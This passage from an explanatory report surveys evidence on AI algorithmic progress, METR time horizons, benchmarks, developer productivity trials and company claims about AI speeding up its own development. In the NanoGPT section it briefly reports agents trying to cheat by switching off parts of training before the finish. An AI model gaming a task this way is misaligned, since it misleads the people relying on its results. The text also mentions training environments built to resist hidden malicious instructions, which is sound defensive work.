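Estimates by Ho and co-authors (2024) imply that algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which innovations were responsible. They removed important innovations from small models to see how much each contributed, and could account for less than a tenfold gain. Other innovations described in the literature multiplied that gain by less than ten, for a total of under 100-fold.

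Most of the missing gain comes from inventions that help more as training runs get larger. In experiments, the transformer needed 6.3 times less computation than its predecessor, the LSTM, in runs of 10^15 operations, and 26 times less in runs thirty times as large. A 2022 rule for dividing computation between model size and the amount of training text also helps much more in large runs. If these patterns hold up to 10^23 operations, the combined gain is over 20,000x.

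According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, if companies had never trained models with more than 10^18 operations, the same inventions would have brought an efficiency gain of only about 155x, or about half as many doublings as they actually brought. Nearly all of that smaller gain comes from the switch to the transformer, so progress with a fixed amount of computation could be very slow without another invention as important.

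Cunningham and colleagues warn that better algorithms may help only on bigger computers, which could stall a software-driven takeoff. They illustrate this with an extreme case in which capability equals training compute T multiplied by the smaller of T and algorithmic efficiency A. With T fixed at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising A further to 1,000 adds nothing.

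The evidence that gains from better algorithms strictly depend on scale is weak. Gundlach and colleagues trained no model with more than about 10^18 operations, so their 20,000x figure depends on extending their curves by five orders of magnitude. They also left out improvements in data and in the later stages of training. Ho, writing in February 2026, noted that AI had improved over the previous year without much growth in training computation, which is hard to explain if better algorithms only help at larger scale.

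Forethought argues that dependence on scale could also make a software explosion more likely. If larger computers make new kinds of algorithms worthwhile, automated researchers who start with far more computing power than companies have today might find many improvements that nobody can discover now. This is speculative, but it shows why past progress is a poor guide to what they could do with a fixed stock of chips. Gundlach and colleagues' finding therefore weakens the historical case for a software-only takeoff but doesn't show that one is impossible. If future gains depend less on scale, slower growth in computing power need not prevent such a takeoff.

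### The supply of data

Much of what researchers call algorithmic progress may be better data. Ho cites the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who says that companies used to train on raw web text and now use heavily processed, often artificial data aimed at the tasks they care about. Good data can greatly reduce the computation needed for training. In *distillation*, for example, a model is trained on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early case, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with about 3% of the training computation.

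AI companies now spend billions of dollars a year on data from outside suppliers. Some of that money pays for virtual environments, in which a model can attempt a task repeatedly and receive a score each time. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article in the online publication Transformer, describes a dispute over whether such methods could supply enough data for an intelligence explosion. Tom Davidson thinks they could. Like the AI Futures Project, he expects automated researchers to quickly find an algorithm that learns as efficiently as people do. An AI that could then master law, games and drug discovery from digital practice would need only a little real-world data to learn physical work.

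Tom Reed, formerly a researcher at the think tank GovAI, doubts that AI could even master AI research this way. The work includes running enormous computer clusters and producing the chips, and much of the knowledge exists only in workers' heads. Reed thinks that even if every employee of the chip maker TSMC wore a camera and explained their work aloud, it would take months to gather enough material, and the first attempt to train on it would fail. He expects many small delays like this to lengthen a takeoff by several years.

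People who build training environments have already run into a shortage of expertise. Trajectory Labs, run by Peter McIntyre, makes environments that train models to resist hidden malicious instructions. It needs experts in attacking AI systems to design the tasks, but few are available to hire. This is good evidence about current methods, but Davidson's argument depends on a learning algorithm that nobody has yet built. If someone builds one, much of the shortage could disappear.

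### Catching up and the price of AI

A company that wants to match an existing model has an easier job than the one that built it. It knows the capability is possible, can often read how others achieved it, and may be able to train on the leading model's outputs. By one calculation in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, the computation needed to match an existing capability falls about 60-fold a year. At that rate, a capability that first required the world's largest training run would need about a thousandth of the computation 20 months later.

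The published estimates therefore measure rather different things:

| Source | Gain in efficiency per year | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and co-authors (2024) | 3x | Pretraining |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5x | All training, judged by METR's time horizon |
| Epoch AI (Ho's best guess) | 10x | All training |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 1.5x in small runs, 2.5x in the largest | Pretraining, without better data |
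| MIRI | About 60x | Reaching a capability that another model already has |

The 60x figure doesn't mean that the leading companies improve at that pace, since they have nobody to copy, or that their competitors will overtake them. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that borrowed ideas probably can't make up for having a tenth of the computing power. Even a company that knew immediately how a new model worked would need perhaps three months to train its own, while the leader kept improving.

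The price of *running* a model matters more for diffusion than the cost of training it. *Price of Progress*, by Gundlach and colleagues, examined open models, which many competing firms can host, and estimated that better algorithms alone cut the cost of a given level of performance about threefold a year, a result quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). If chips also keep giving 49% more performance per dollar each year, the cost falls about 4.5-fold a year, and work that costs $100 today would cost about $1 in three years. Shortages can interrupt the decline, and Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the hourly price of AI chips had risen about 30% that year.

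Falling prices remove one obstacle to using AI. An insurer that can't afford to have AI check every claim today may be able to in two years. But many of the delays that Narayanan and Kapoor describe have little to do with price. If the cost of having AI read an X-ray falls from 50 cents to 5, a hospital saves almost nothing compared with a radiologist's salary, and it still has to decide who is responsible for a missed tumour.

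Spending on chips is an even weaker measure of how much AI changes the economy. Outside estimates suggest that Meta used around half of its AI computing power in mid-2025 to recommend posts and advertisements, not for frontier AI. A company may also buy ten times as many chips because its AI has become ten times as useful or because each further improvement has become much more expensive, and chip sales would be the same in both cases.

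## Capability tests and trials on real projects

Test scores measure AI capability more directly than chip sales do, but the best models now reach the top of new tests within months. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games without instructions, so the player must work out the rules by trying things. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize foundation released the test in March 2026, the best AI model scored under 1%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% with software that also preserved its earlier reasoning. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels.

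This came early but surprised neither camp. In Asterisk's joint essay, both had thought it possible that AI would outscore the best humans even on ARC-AGI-3 by 2027 or 2028. They disagree about what such a score implies for work.

The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests, rose from about 126 in March 2023 (GPT-4) to 142 in December 2024 (OpenAI's o1) and 167 in September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra). That is a gain of 16 points in the first 21 months and 25 in the next 21. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to a doubling of METR's 80% time horizon. By that rule, the horizon has doubled about every four months since the end of 2024.

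Anthropic's models may have improved faster than this. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the models' scores on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the index, had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Naam notes that part of the gain came from catching up with competitors. Zvi Mowshowitz concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone would also fit a single jump with Claude Mythos followed by growth at the old rate. The case for lasting acceleration therefore depends on models that Anthropic has not released.

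### How METR measures a time horizon

An employer can't tell from an index score what work a model could do. METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) to express capability in a more familiar unit. METR began with 170 tasks, mostly in software, ranging from single steps that take a second to research problems that take an expert a full day. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that the range had to be so wide because no single test was both easy enough for GPT-2 and hard enough for the models of 2025.

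METR first timed skilled people on the tasks. According to a review on the blog emptysqua.re, METR paid them extra for speed or success, and counted an attempt as failed if the person gave up, submitted a wrong answer or reached the eight-hour limit. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful people's times, which one very slow person affects less than an ordinary average. AI models then attempted the same tasks with no time limit.

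For each model, METR fits a curve that relates its success rate to the length of the task:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs to complete the task, and k describes how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the success rate is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the success rate is 80%.

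The human times are a weak point. People who would have needed ten hours count as failures, so the hardest tasks look shorter than they are. But the testers were unfamiliar with the code, which makes tasks look longer. Naam reports an estimate that a specialist might be up to ten times faster. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, adds that METR relied on a very small group of testers from its own circle. His conclusion that the graph shows almost nothing of substance goes too far, because METR found that human time strongly predicts whether a model succeeds. If all the times were three times too long, every horizon would be too, but the rate of growth would be the same.

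### The latest readings

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

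The first four rows come from an enlarged set of 228 tasks that METR (2026) introduced in January. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* (Faster, Please!) reports that Claude Mythos Preview later reached roughly 16 hours, although METR warned that measurements at that level are noisy.

METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks to its task set in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, with the new tasks included, models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish work that takes a person about a week, and that this time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase each year.

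The doubling time depends partly on which tasks METR includes. With the January task set, it was 196 days measured since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The older tasks had given 109 days since 2024. The new tasks steepened the trend because they lowered GPT-4's estimated horizon and raised GPT-5's by 55%. The newest figure, November's 3.6 months, is about 110 days. That is longer than January's 89 days, but METR used a different set of tasks to measure it.

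The recent values are also uncertain because METR can only locate a model's limit with tasks that the model fails. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the January set. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the rest. Cotra, who works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that she didn't take the 12-hour figure literally. The upper end of its interval is 12 times the lower end, a gap equal to over a year of progress at the current rate. The November set has longer tasks, which should help, but most of its human times are also estimates.

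### What a higher success rate costs

A 50% success rate is enough if someone can quickly check the result and try again, but not for a payroll system. On METR's original tasks, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes but an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to figures quoted by tdko, a contributor to the forum LessWrong.

These two points determine the whole curve. If the curve held at higher success rates, GPT-5's horizon would be about four minutes at 95% and half a minute at 99%. METR can't use its tasks to confirm the last figure, since even a few faulty tasks would distort it, but the calculation shows how much reliability matters for forecasts. If horizons double every four months and the curve keeps its shape, the 80% horizon will reach today's 50% horizon in about ten months, and the 99% horizon will reach it in almost three years.

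Someone who wants AI that rarely fails can therefore accept METR's trend and still expect to wait much longer than the headline figure suggests. The extra wait would be constant, though, and three years is far less than the decades Narayanan and Kapoor expect. Their forecast can be right only if reliability improves more slowly than the 50% horizon, or if other obstacles matter more. A commenter on *METR Time Horizons* noticed in 2026 that the 50% horizon had begun to grow faster than the 80% horizon, after years of growing at the same rate. With intervals as wide as Opus 4.6's, this could easily be noise.

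### Tests closer to paid work

Witkin quotes METR's list of differences between its tasks and real ones, several of which make the tests easier. A program marks every answer, so the tasks must have clear goals and require little judgement. The model works without people or other AI agents. Few tasks require it to use a limited resource sparingly, and few punish a single mistake.

OpenAI's GDPval, from September 2025, uses human experts instead of a program to grade the AI's work. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, written by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. A task might ask for a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Experts in the same occupation compare the AI's work with a professional's, without knowing which is which. In the first round, they rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the professional's in just under half of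 the comparisons. By December, OpenAI reported 71% for GPT-5.2.

The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published in October 2025, produced very different results for the same generation of models. It consists of 240 complete projects that freelancers had already done for pay, taking an average of 29 hours each. They include product animations, architectural drawings and small video games. Human evaluators decided whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects.

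Two things explain most of the difference. A GDPval task comes with clear instructions and the necessary documents, and usually requires producing only one document, whereas a freelance project may require dozens of files that have to fit together. Many of the freelance projects also involved video, sound or three-dimensional design, which the language models of 2025 handled badly. The low freelance score therefore partly reflects missing skills, which could improve quickly. Both first results are more than a year old, and GDPval scores rose by more than 20 points in three months, so it would be more useful to compare how much each score has risen since then.

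Software allows a more direct comparison because the same work can go through both automated tests and human review. METR asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into an open-source program, to review 296 AI-written changes to three projects from SWE-bench. They would have rejected about half of the changes that had passed the automated tests. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) attributes the rejections to poor code quality and violations of project conventions. Rejected code may still be useful, since a maintainer might ask a human contributor for the same corrections. But a company that counted every change that passed the tests as finished would overestimate its output by about a factor of two, and it would still need someone to identify the unacceptable changes.

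The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the NanoGPT competition, in which AI agents stopped making progress after spending a few thousand dollars. Since May 2024, volunteers have cut NanoGPT's training time from about 45 minutes to under two. Each of six models started from the volunteers' 78th record, set in March 2026, and could spend up to $10,000. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 found no improvements that survived checking, while GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The project's maintainer, who judged the agents' ideas, thought about 70% of them could in principle be used but found many unoriginal. The agents had an unusually hard starting point because people had already found the easy improvements, but the leading AI companies are in much the same situation with their own training programs.

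Kirgis and colleagues tested more open-ended work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't have learned the answers in training. The agents did all the engineering themselves, which is the part of the job that coding tests measure. But the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results because the agents failed at the part those tests mostly leave out. When the team repeated one of the cases with GPT-5.6 Sol, the outcome was similar. Two papers are too few for a success rate, and the researchers who judged the results may have favoured their own approach to a question they had worked on for months.

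METR's November update supports the same conclusion. In one new task, models had to design an evaluation that METR could use in its own research. Staff judged none of the designs useful, and models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But the designs are improving. Faisal reports that a year earlier METR would have placed every model's attempt "clearly below the bar", and that Claude Opus 5.5 is now "borderline above" it. Models seem to be getting better at judgement as well as at coding, from a much lower starting point, though METR has too few such tasks to say how fast.

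### Is real work falling further behind?

Narayanan and Kapoor think that most benchmarks have poor *construct validity*, which means they don't measure the ability they are supposed to. Narayanan's World Bank slides use the bar exam as an example. AI can pass it, but lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions. He would judge new methods by benchmarks, products by studies of how much they help people, and adoption by surveys and economic data. On this view, AI could get top scores on every existing test and employers would still have good reasons to keep their staff.

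*AI 2027* accepts a smaller gap between test results and performance on real projects. It treats RE-Bench and HCAST, the collections that supply METR's longer tasks, as important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research.

Whether the gap between tests and real work grows matters more than its size at one moment. If AI's horizon in real work is always a tenth of its horizon in tests, and both double every 3.6 months, real work stays one year behind. Forecasters could then correct for the difference, as Thomas Kwa suggests in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. But if the horizon in real work doubled half as often, the delay would grow by six months every year.

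The best data on this come from inside OpenAI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often its agents complete the research tasks that employees give them:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Fitting METR's curve to the October figures gives a 50% horizon of a little over two hours. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a two-hour horizon on METR's tests, so real work at OpenAI is about a year and a half behind the tests. For March, the same calculation gives about 50 minutes, but this is a rough estimate because it extends the curve to tasks shorter than two hours. If the true rate for the longer tasks had been 15% instead of 13%, the estimate would be 35 minutes. The 50% horizon in real work has therefore been doubling roughly every three and a half to five months, and the fast end of that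 range matches the rate of doubling on the tests.

The results at 80% success are worse for *AI 2027*'s forecast than those at 50%. Naam estimates the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for impossible requests and broken tools, and about nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on ECI scores are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. At METR's current doubling time, a 33-fold gap means a delay of 18 months, about the same as at 50%. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon has grown far more slowly than the test trend, so this delay is getting longer.

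The two results are compatible if AI is improving quickly at some kinds of work and slowly at others. OpenAI's agents succeed at 79% of tasks that involve monitoring a training run, but only 35% of those that involve starting one and 25% of those that involve writing code to run finished models. Among broader categories, they do better at communication (69%) than at building research infrastructure (43%), according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. If a quarter of all short tasks are of a kind that agents nearly always fail, the overall success rate can't reach 80% at any task length, however good agents become at everything else. The 80% horizon would hardly move for a long time and might then rise abruptly once agents learned the missing skill.

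Even OpenAI's figures may mislead, because employees choose which tasks to give the agents. As agents improve, researchers give them harder and vaguer tasks, so the success rate can stay flat while the agents get much better. The success rate can also rise without any improvement in the agents if people learn to avoid the tasks that agents usually fail. A changing mix of tasks could therefore hide a lag between test results and performance on real work, or suggest a lag that doesn't exist.

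Kwa mentions a simple way to separate these effects by having older models attempt the tasks people now give newer ones. If OpenAI gave October's tasks to the models it was using in March, any difference in success would come from the models alone. Repeating this every few months, with people who know the project judging the results, would show whether the delay is constant. It would also reduce a large uncertainty in forecasts that start from time horizons. Kwa points out that in the AI Futures Project's model, changing only the assumption about whether horizon growth speeds up can move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

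## Randomised trials and company reports on how much AI speeds up AI development

An AI that completes half of its tasks may save its user a lot of time or waste it, depending on how long it takes to notice and fix the failures. The most reliable way to measure the effect is a randomised trial, in which people are randomly allowed or forbidden to use AI for each piece of work. The best trials so far have studied open-source programmers. But the speed of people at AI companies matters most for a takeoff, and nearly everything outsiders know about them comes from the companies themselves.

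### Two trials with open-source developers

Becker, Rush and colleagues ran METR's first trial between February and June 2025 and reported it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 real tasks in large projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. Because they had defined the tasks beforehand, they couldn't make AI look productive by splitting the work into smaller pieces or writing longer code. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

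Tasks took the developers 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to cut the time per task by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted time savings of almost 40%.

Earlier experiments had found speedups of 21% and 56%, but on artificial tasks such as building a basic web server. The developers in METR's study worked on projects they knew well, which averaged over a million lines of code and had strict standards. Becker and colleagues warned that METR's result might not hold elsewhere or for later models. The result is of little use for judging current AI, but the gap between what the developers believed and what METR measured still matters because most newer evidence consists of similar beliefs.

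METR began a second study in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for the returning developers (a speedup of about 1.2x) and by 4% for the new ones (about 1.04x). Both confidence intervals include zero effect. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), found speedups from 5% to 25% depending on the task and developer.

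METR thinks its figures are probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

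A rough calculation shows how much the missing tasks could matter. Suppose AI saves 4% of the time on submitted tasks, and developers withheld a fifth of their work, where AI makes them ten times as fast. The overall speedup would be about 1.3x. If they withheld half and AI did that half instantly, it would be 2.1x. METR believes the problem affects only a minority of tasks and developers, so a speedup much above 2x is unlikely for the people who took part. The calculation doesn't cover developers who refused to take part, who may gain the most.

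Task-by-task trials also can't measure what happens when people reorganise their work around AI. A developer who runs five agents at once and spends the day checking their output can't switch back to the old way of working for every second task. Some participants worked on something else while an agent ran and found it hard to say how long either job took. The trials leave out work that nobody would attempt without AI, and they ended before the release of models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. METR has considered giving each developer AI for all tasks or for none. That would let people reorganise their work, but volunteers for the group without AI would be even harder to find.

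### What the companies count

Anthropic's best-known figure is that, by May 2026, Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged (approved and added to its codebase). According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, its typical engineer also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

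Other companies' statements are vaguer because they describe how widely staff use AI, but not how much of the work it does. In a statement quoted by Chan and colleagues, Google says its staff use AI in almost all work that involves writing code, technical design or coming up with research ideas, though "to different degrees depending on the task". OpenAI says practically all parts of the company use AI assistance.

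In September 2026, Anthropic published an index that tries to measure how much of its AI research and development is done by AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses a six-level scale from Epoch AI, from AL0 (no AI) to AL5 (fully autonomous AI). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February, and collaborated or led in over 90%. It did none of the measured work at AL5, where it would have to find the problem itself and put its solution into use without human involvement.

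The index is more informative than a line count, but it measures how much direction people give, not how much time they save. Claude might lead a job that would have taken someone an hour, or one that nobody would otherwise have done. Anthropic based the ratings on Slack messages and other internal records, so outsiders can't reproduce them.

OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In October, its agents completed only 35% of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that employees gave them. These results are compatible, because a system may succeed at some well-specified projects lasting days and still fail at most of the shorter tasks people give it. But the announcement doesn't mean that OpenAI can leave days of ordinary research to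 AI.

None of these figures measures how much faster AI progress has become. Before METR's November report, Anthropic had found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress due to AI. The AI Futures Project infers a speedup of 1.7x from that report, which is also less than a doubling.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns in *When AI Builds AI* that evidence about automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". This warning applies to all the evidence in this part of the debate. Anthropic plans to let several outside organisations place evaluators in the company with access comparable to that of its employees, according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. These evaluators could check how Anthropic rated the work and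 find out how long people spend supervising it.

### Why AI can write most of the code and save little time

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the speedup of a whole job when only part of it becomes faster:

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the part that got faster, and s is how many times faster that part became. If coding takes 40% of an engineer's time and becomes ten times faster, it drops to 4% of the original time, and the other 60% is unchanged. The whole job takes 64% of the original time, a speedup of about 1.6x. If coding became instant, the speedup would be only 1.7x.

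AI can also write 80% of the code without making coding ten times faster. Suppose an engineer spends 16 hours of a 40-hour week coding. AI then takes over 80% of the code, but describing the work to the AI and checking the results take half as long as writing that code by hand. Coding now takes 9.6 hours and the whole week's work takes 33.6 hours, a speedup of 1.2x, which is the same as METR measured among its returning developers.

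Human code review has become this kind of limit at Anthropic, which calls it a textbook case of Amdahl's law, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic now has Claude check proposed changes before they enter the codebase. When the company tested this reviewer on old code, it found that Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. An AI reviewer can clearly save some human effort, but this result doesn't come close to justifying an end to human review.

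By the same formula, AI would have to make about 83% of an engineer's original work ten times faster for the engineer to get four times as much done. Coding alone doesn't make up that much of the work, so AI would also have to take over most of the experiments, debugging and analysis.

### What staff believe

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic finds this estimate plausible but expects the true figure to be somewhat lower.

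METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers, academics and company founders, between February and April 2026. It asked separately about speed, meaning how much longer the same tasks would take without AI, and value, meaning how much more useful a person's work has become with AI. The median answer was 3x for speed but between 1.4x and 2x for value, depending on how METR phrased the question.

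AI can speed up work by more than it raises the work's value, because it encourages people to do tasks that used to take too long to be worthwhile. Suppose a researcher spends 30 hours a week on her main project and, with AI, does what used to take 50. In another ten hours, she uses AI to build dashboards that would have taken 70 hours by hand. She has done 120 hours of work in 40, so her speedup is 3x. If the dashboards are worth only as much as ten hours of unaided work on the main project, her week's work is 1.5 times as valuable as it would have been without AI.

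Anthropic reports that in April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that greatly reduced one kind of software error. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. The fixes were useful, but they would not have been worth four years of someone's time, so it would be a mistake to count them as four years of extra research. METR suspects that people who answer Anthropic's surveys sometimes count this way.

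| Source | Period | Effect of AI | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues | Early 2025 | 0.84x | Measured speed |
| Becker and colleagues | Early 2025 | 1.25x | Speed developers believed they had |
| METR | Late 2025 | 1.04x to 1.2x | Measured speed, probably too low |
| METR | Early 2026 | 3x | Self-reported speed |
| METR | Early 2026 | 1.4x to 2x | Self-reported value |
| Anthropic | March 2026 | 4x | Self-reported output |

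Trials and self-reports disagree most clearly about early 2025. METR's survey respondents recalled a gain of 1.3x for March 2025, close to what the developers in the first trial believed at the time, but the trial measured a slowdown. The developers overestimated the gain by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff overestimated by the same factor, their 4x would be about 2.7x. But there is no good reason to expect the factor to stay constant. People may judge better now that AI finishes whole tasks, or worse because they have forgotten how long the work takes by hand.

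By early 2026 the evidence is easier to reconcile, because a true gain between 1.2x and 2x for experienced developers would fit both the survey answers about value and the later trial, which probably understates the gain. METR's own staff, who know about the gap in the first trial, reported the lowest gains of any group. METR looked closely at seven people who answered 10x or more to at least two of the value questions. It could inspect the public work of two, and was confident that both had exaggerated. The survey may also have attracted enthusiasts, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

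Anthropic's 4x figure is harder to reconcile with the trials. Its staff get new models before anyone else and can adapt their tools to them, so they may gain more than open-source volunteers. Without a trial at the company, nobody can tell how much of the difference is real.

### Easy gains first

METR's experiment with NanoGPT avoids self-reports by letting AI agents work alone. The Decoder explains that METR used it to estimate each model's *expenditure horizon*, the budget below which AI achieves more improvement than people for the same money and above which it achieves less. METR interviewed two of the project's most active volunteers and also had an AI model estimate the effort behind each improvement. Both methods gave about 16 hours of human work for each 1% gain in speed, most of it spent on ideas that failed.

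The expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300, the cost of about 22 hours of human work at METR's assumed wage. By comparison, all the human work on NanoGPT so far would have cost about $250,000. The agents also tried to cheat, for example by switching off parts of the training just before the finish. METR didn't test models newer than Claude Opus 4.8, or people working with AI, which is how AI companies do research.

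Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, offer an explanation for why agents start well and then stall. They compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. People can reach every apple, while a cheap robot quickly picks the low ones and can't reach the rest. The share of apples left on the tree is:

apples left = λ · e^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − λ) · e^(−r_H·x_H)

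Here λ is the share of apples within the robot's reach, x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on people and agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which each finds apples per dollar. The first term covers the low apples, which both can pick, and the second covers the high apples, which only people can reach.

For example, suppose that people find half of the remaining improvements for every $100,000 spent, and that agents work ten times as fast per dollar but can reach only half of the tree of possible improvements.

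| Budget | Agents alone find | People alone find |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 38% | 13% |
| $100,000 | 50% | 50% |
| $300,000 | 50% | 88% |

The expenditure horizon is $100,000 in this case. A company with that budget would do best to spend about $32,000 on agents and the rest on people, and it would then find about 65% of the improvements. It shouldn't dismiss its researchers just because agents match them at one budget.

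The model also explains why the same generation of AI can look superhuman in one test and weak in another. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved a speedup of about 3x in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52x in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4x, so the original code had plenty of easy improvements left. On NanoGPT, which volunteers had already made over 30 times faster, Opus 4.8 gained only 1.5%. Volunteers had earlier cut the training time by 21% with one invention, a training method called Muon that other AI developers have since adopted.

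If Cunningham and Shetty are right, each new model brings a one-time jump in AI research, after which progress returns to the pace that people can sustain. Frequent releases could make a series of jumps look like smooth growth. Progress would become self-sustaining only if each generation of agents, without human help, improved its successor by more than its predecessor had improved it. Whether that happens depends on how many fairly easy improvements remain to be found, which is unknown. Cunningham and Shetty's model also leaves out two effects they acknowledge: AI helps people find harder improvements, and human discoveries create new easy ones.

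### Can AI decide which experiments to run?

Many of the harder advances in AI development require good judgement about what to try. Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a detour while working with Claude, and had various models propose a next step. An AI judge with access to the session's outcome rated Opus 4.5's suggestion above the researcher's choice in 51% of cases, and Mythos Preview's in 64%. This shows improvement between models, but it is a poor comparison with people, because Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researcher had made a doubtful decision.

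*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) makes a fairer comparison. The model under test chooses experiments and interprets the results, while a separate AI, the same one for every model and person, writes and runs the code. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions. Models are compared with the best human attempt at each of the eight tasks, and a model that reaches the same score with half the computing time gets a multiplier of 2x.

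Opus 5.5 reached a multiplier of 2.3x (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37) at about a thirtieth of what the experts cost. The best models' multiplier has doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. Newer models reach a good result much sooner, but the quality of their final results is improving no faster than before, having doubled about every 15 months since 2023.

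When Jaffe and Sherburn put the faster trend into the AI Futures Project's model, a substitution they call naive, the probability that better research taste alone could sustain an acceleration rose from 51% to 88%. The tasks give quick feedback and are easy to check, unlike a decision about which new kind of model to train over several months. Still, AI has matched experts at part of the work that was expected to remain human the longest, so forecasts that treat human judgement as a lasting bottleneck need better evidence than they did a year ago.

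### Extrapolating the speedup

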